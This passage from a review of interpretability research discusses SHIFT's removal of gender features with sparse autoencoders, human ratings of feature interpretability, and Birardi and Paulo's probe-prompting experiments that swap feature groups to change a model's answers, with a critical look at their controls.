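The third and fourth rows are the most relevant to readability. In the third, the researchers used data in which gender and profession are independent, and ablated the features that contributed most to predicting gender. People without such data chose a better set to ablate just by reading what each feature responds to and promotes. The labels therefore contained information that the size of a feature's effect did not. SHIFT would not have worked with neurons, because people could interpret almost none of them.

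Human ratings gave a similar result. Marks and colleagues asked people to score, from 0 to 100, how interpretable features and neurons were. The most important features for the biographies averaged 81.5, compared with 52.8 for random features and 36.0 for the most important neurons. The raters came from an online group of machine learning researchers interested in AI alignment, so other people might find the features less clear.

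People chose the features without using the edges, and later versions of the method drop the graph. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that a single SAE at one point in the model can be enough, in which case there are no edges between layers. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, automates the choice of features by ranking them by how much they contribute to a small classifier for the unwanted signal, such as gender.

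SAE quality affects results on this task. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) trains specialized SAEs to capture rare concepts and reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.5 per cent, compared with 76.0 for a general-purpose SAE. Some of the gain could come from selecting features with balanced data instead of human judgement. Even so, the result is further evidence that better SAEs would have helped Udell.

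### Swapping one answer for another

Birardi and Paulo make attribution graphs easier to read by sorting the features into named groups, and test whether the names are right. Their method, probe prompting, starts from a graph for a prompt such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A language model writes four or five related prompts, and fixed rules assign each feature a role according to where it is most active across them. One feature seemed to respond to "is", but across the other prompts it was active on whichever word came just before "capital", so the rules named it "Say (capital)". Features with the same role and name form a group.

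For the Dallas prompt, this sorted 458 of 1,182 features into eight groups, including Dallas, Texas, Austin and "Say (Austin)". To test the labels, Birardi and Paulo suppressed the groups for one state and amplified those for another, then checked whether the model gave the second state's capital. They let the attention weights change during the test, which made it harder to pass than one with frozen attention. They ran the same test on book authors, company founders and painters' first names.

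The control uses random features from outside the named groups in place of the named features, with the same number in each layer. The table shows the results when every swap used all the relevant groups at one fixed strength.

| Questions about | New answer appears, named features | New answer appears, random features | Old answer disappears, named features | Old answer disappears, random features |
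|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 31.4% | 4.6% | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| Authors | 6.7% | 0.0% | 64.4% | 88.1% |
| Founders | 23.5% | 0.5% | 64.4% | 87.4% |
| Painters | 4.4% | 0.0% | 37.8% | 74.4% |

For state capitals, random features removed the old answer about as often as the named ones did, and for the other questions they removed it more often. Almost any large disturbance can make a model stop giving its usual answer, which is a reason to be careful with the parenthesis chain in GPT-2, where the main evidence was that ")" disappeared. A specific new answer is much less likely to appear by accident, and the named features produced one far more often than the random features did.

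The headline result for state capitals is higher, at 72.8 per cent, but it comes from an uneven comparison. Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of groups for each pair of states, tuned the strength, and counted the best outcome. The random control had only three attempts, also with tuning. Using the state and capital groups for every pair, with no tuning, gave 43.6 per cent. The control results are also inconsistent, with an average of 4.6 per cent at the fixed strength but only 0.7 per cent for the best of three attempts. The best of three can't be worse than the average, so they probably scored the two figures differently.

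A second control amplifies and suppresses the features with the most influence in the graph, up to the same total influence as the named features. It succeeded for 4.2 per cent of the state pairs. Again, there was only one combination to try instead of seven, but the gap is so large that influence scores alone seem a poor guide to which features determine the answer.

Birardi and Paulo also compared their automatic groups with groups that a person had made for the Dallas graph. Starting from each of the other 49 states, they tried to change the answer to Austin. The automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human ones for 38. The person had selected only 22 features. When Birardi and Paulo shuffled the names among those 22, the swaps never worked, so the names mattered as well as the selection.

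These experiments change groups of features and check how the answer changes, so they mostly test nodes, as SHIFT does, but they also partly test the arrows. The graph for Dallas implies that the city leads to the state and the state to the capital. Changing only the state features produced the new capital for 24.1 per cent of pairs, which supports the second arrow. Changing only the city features did so for just 8.3 per cent, although the first arrow implies that this should work too. The original city was still in the prompt and available to the attention layers, which may have counteracted the change. Recording whether the state features respond when the city features change would test the first arrow directly.
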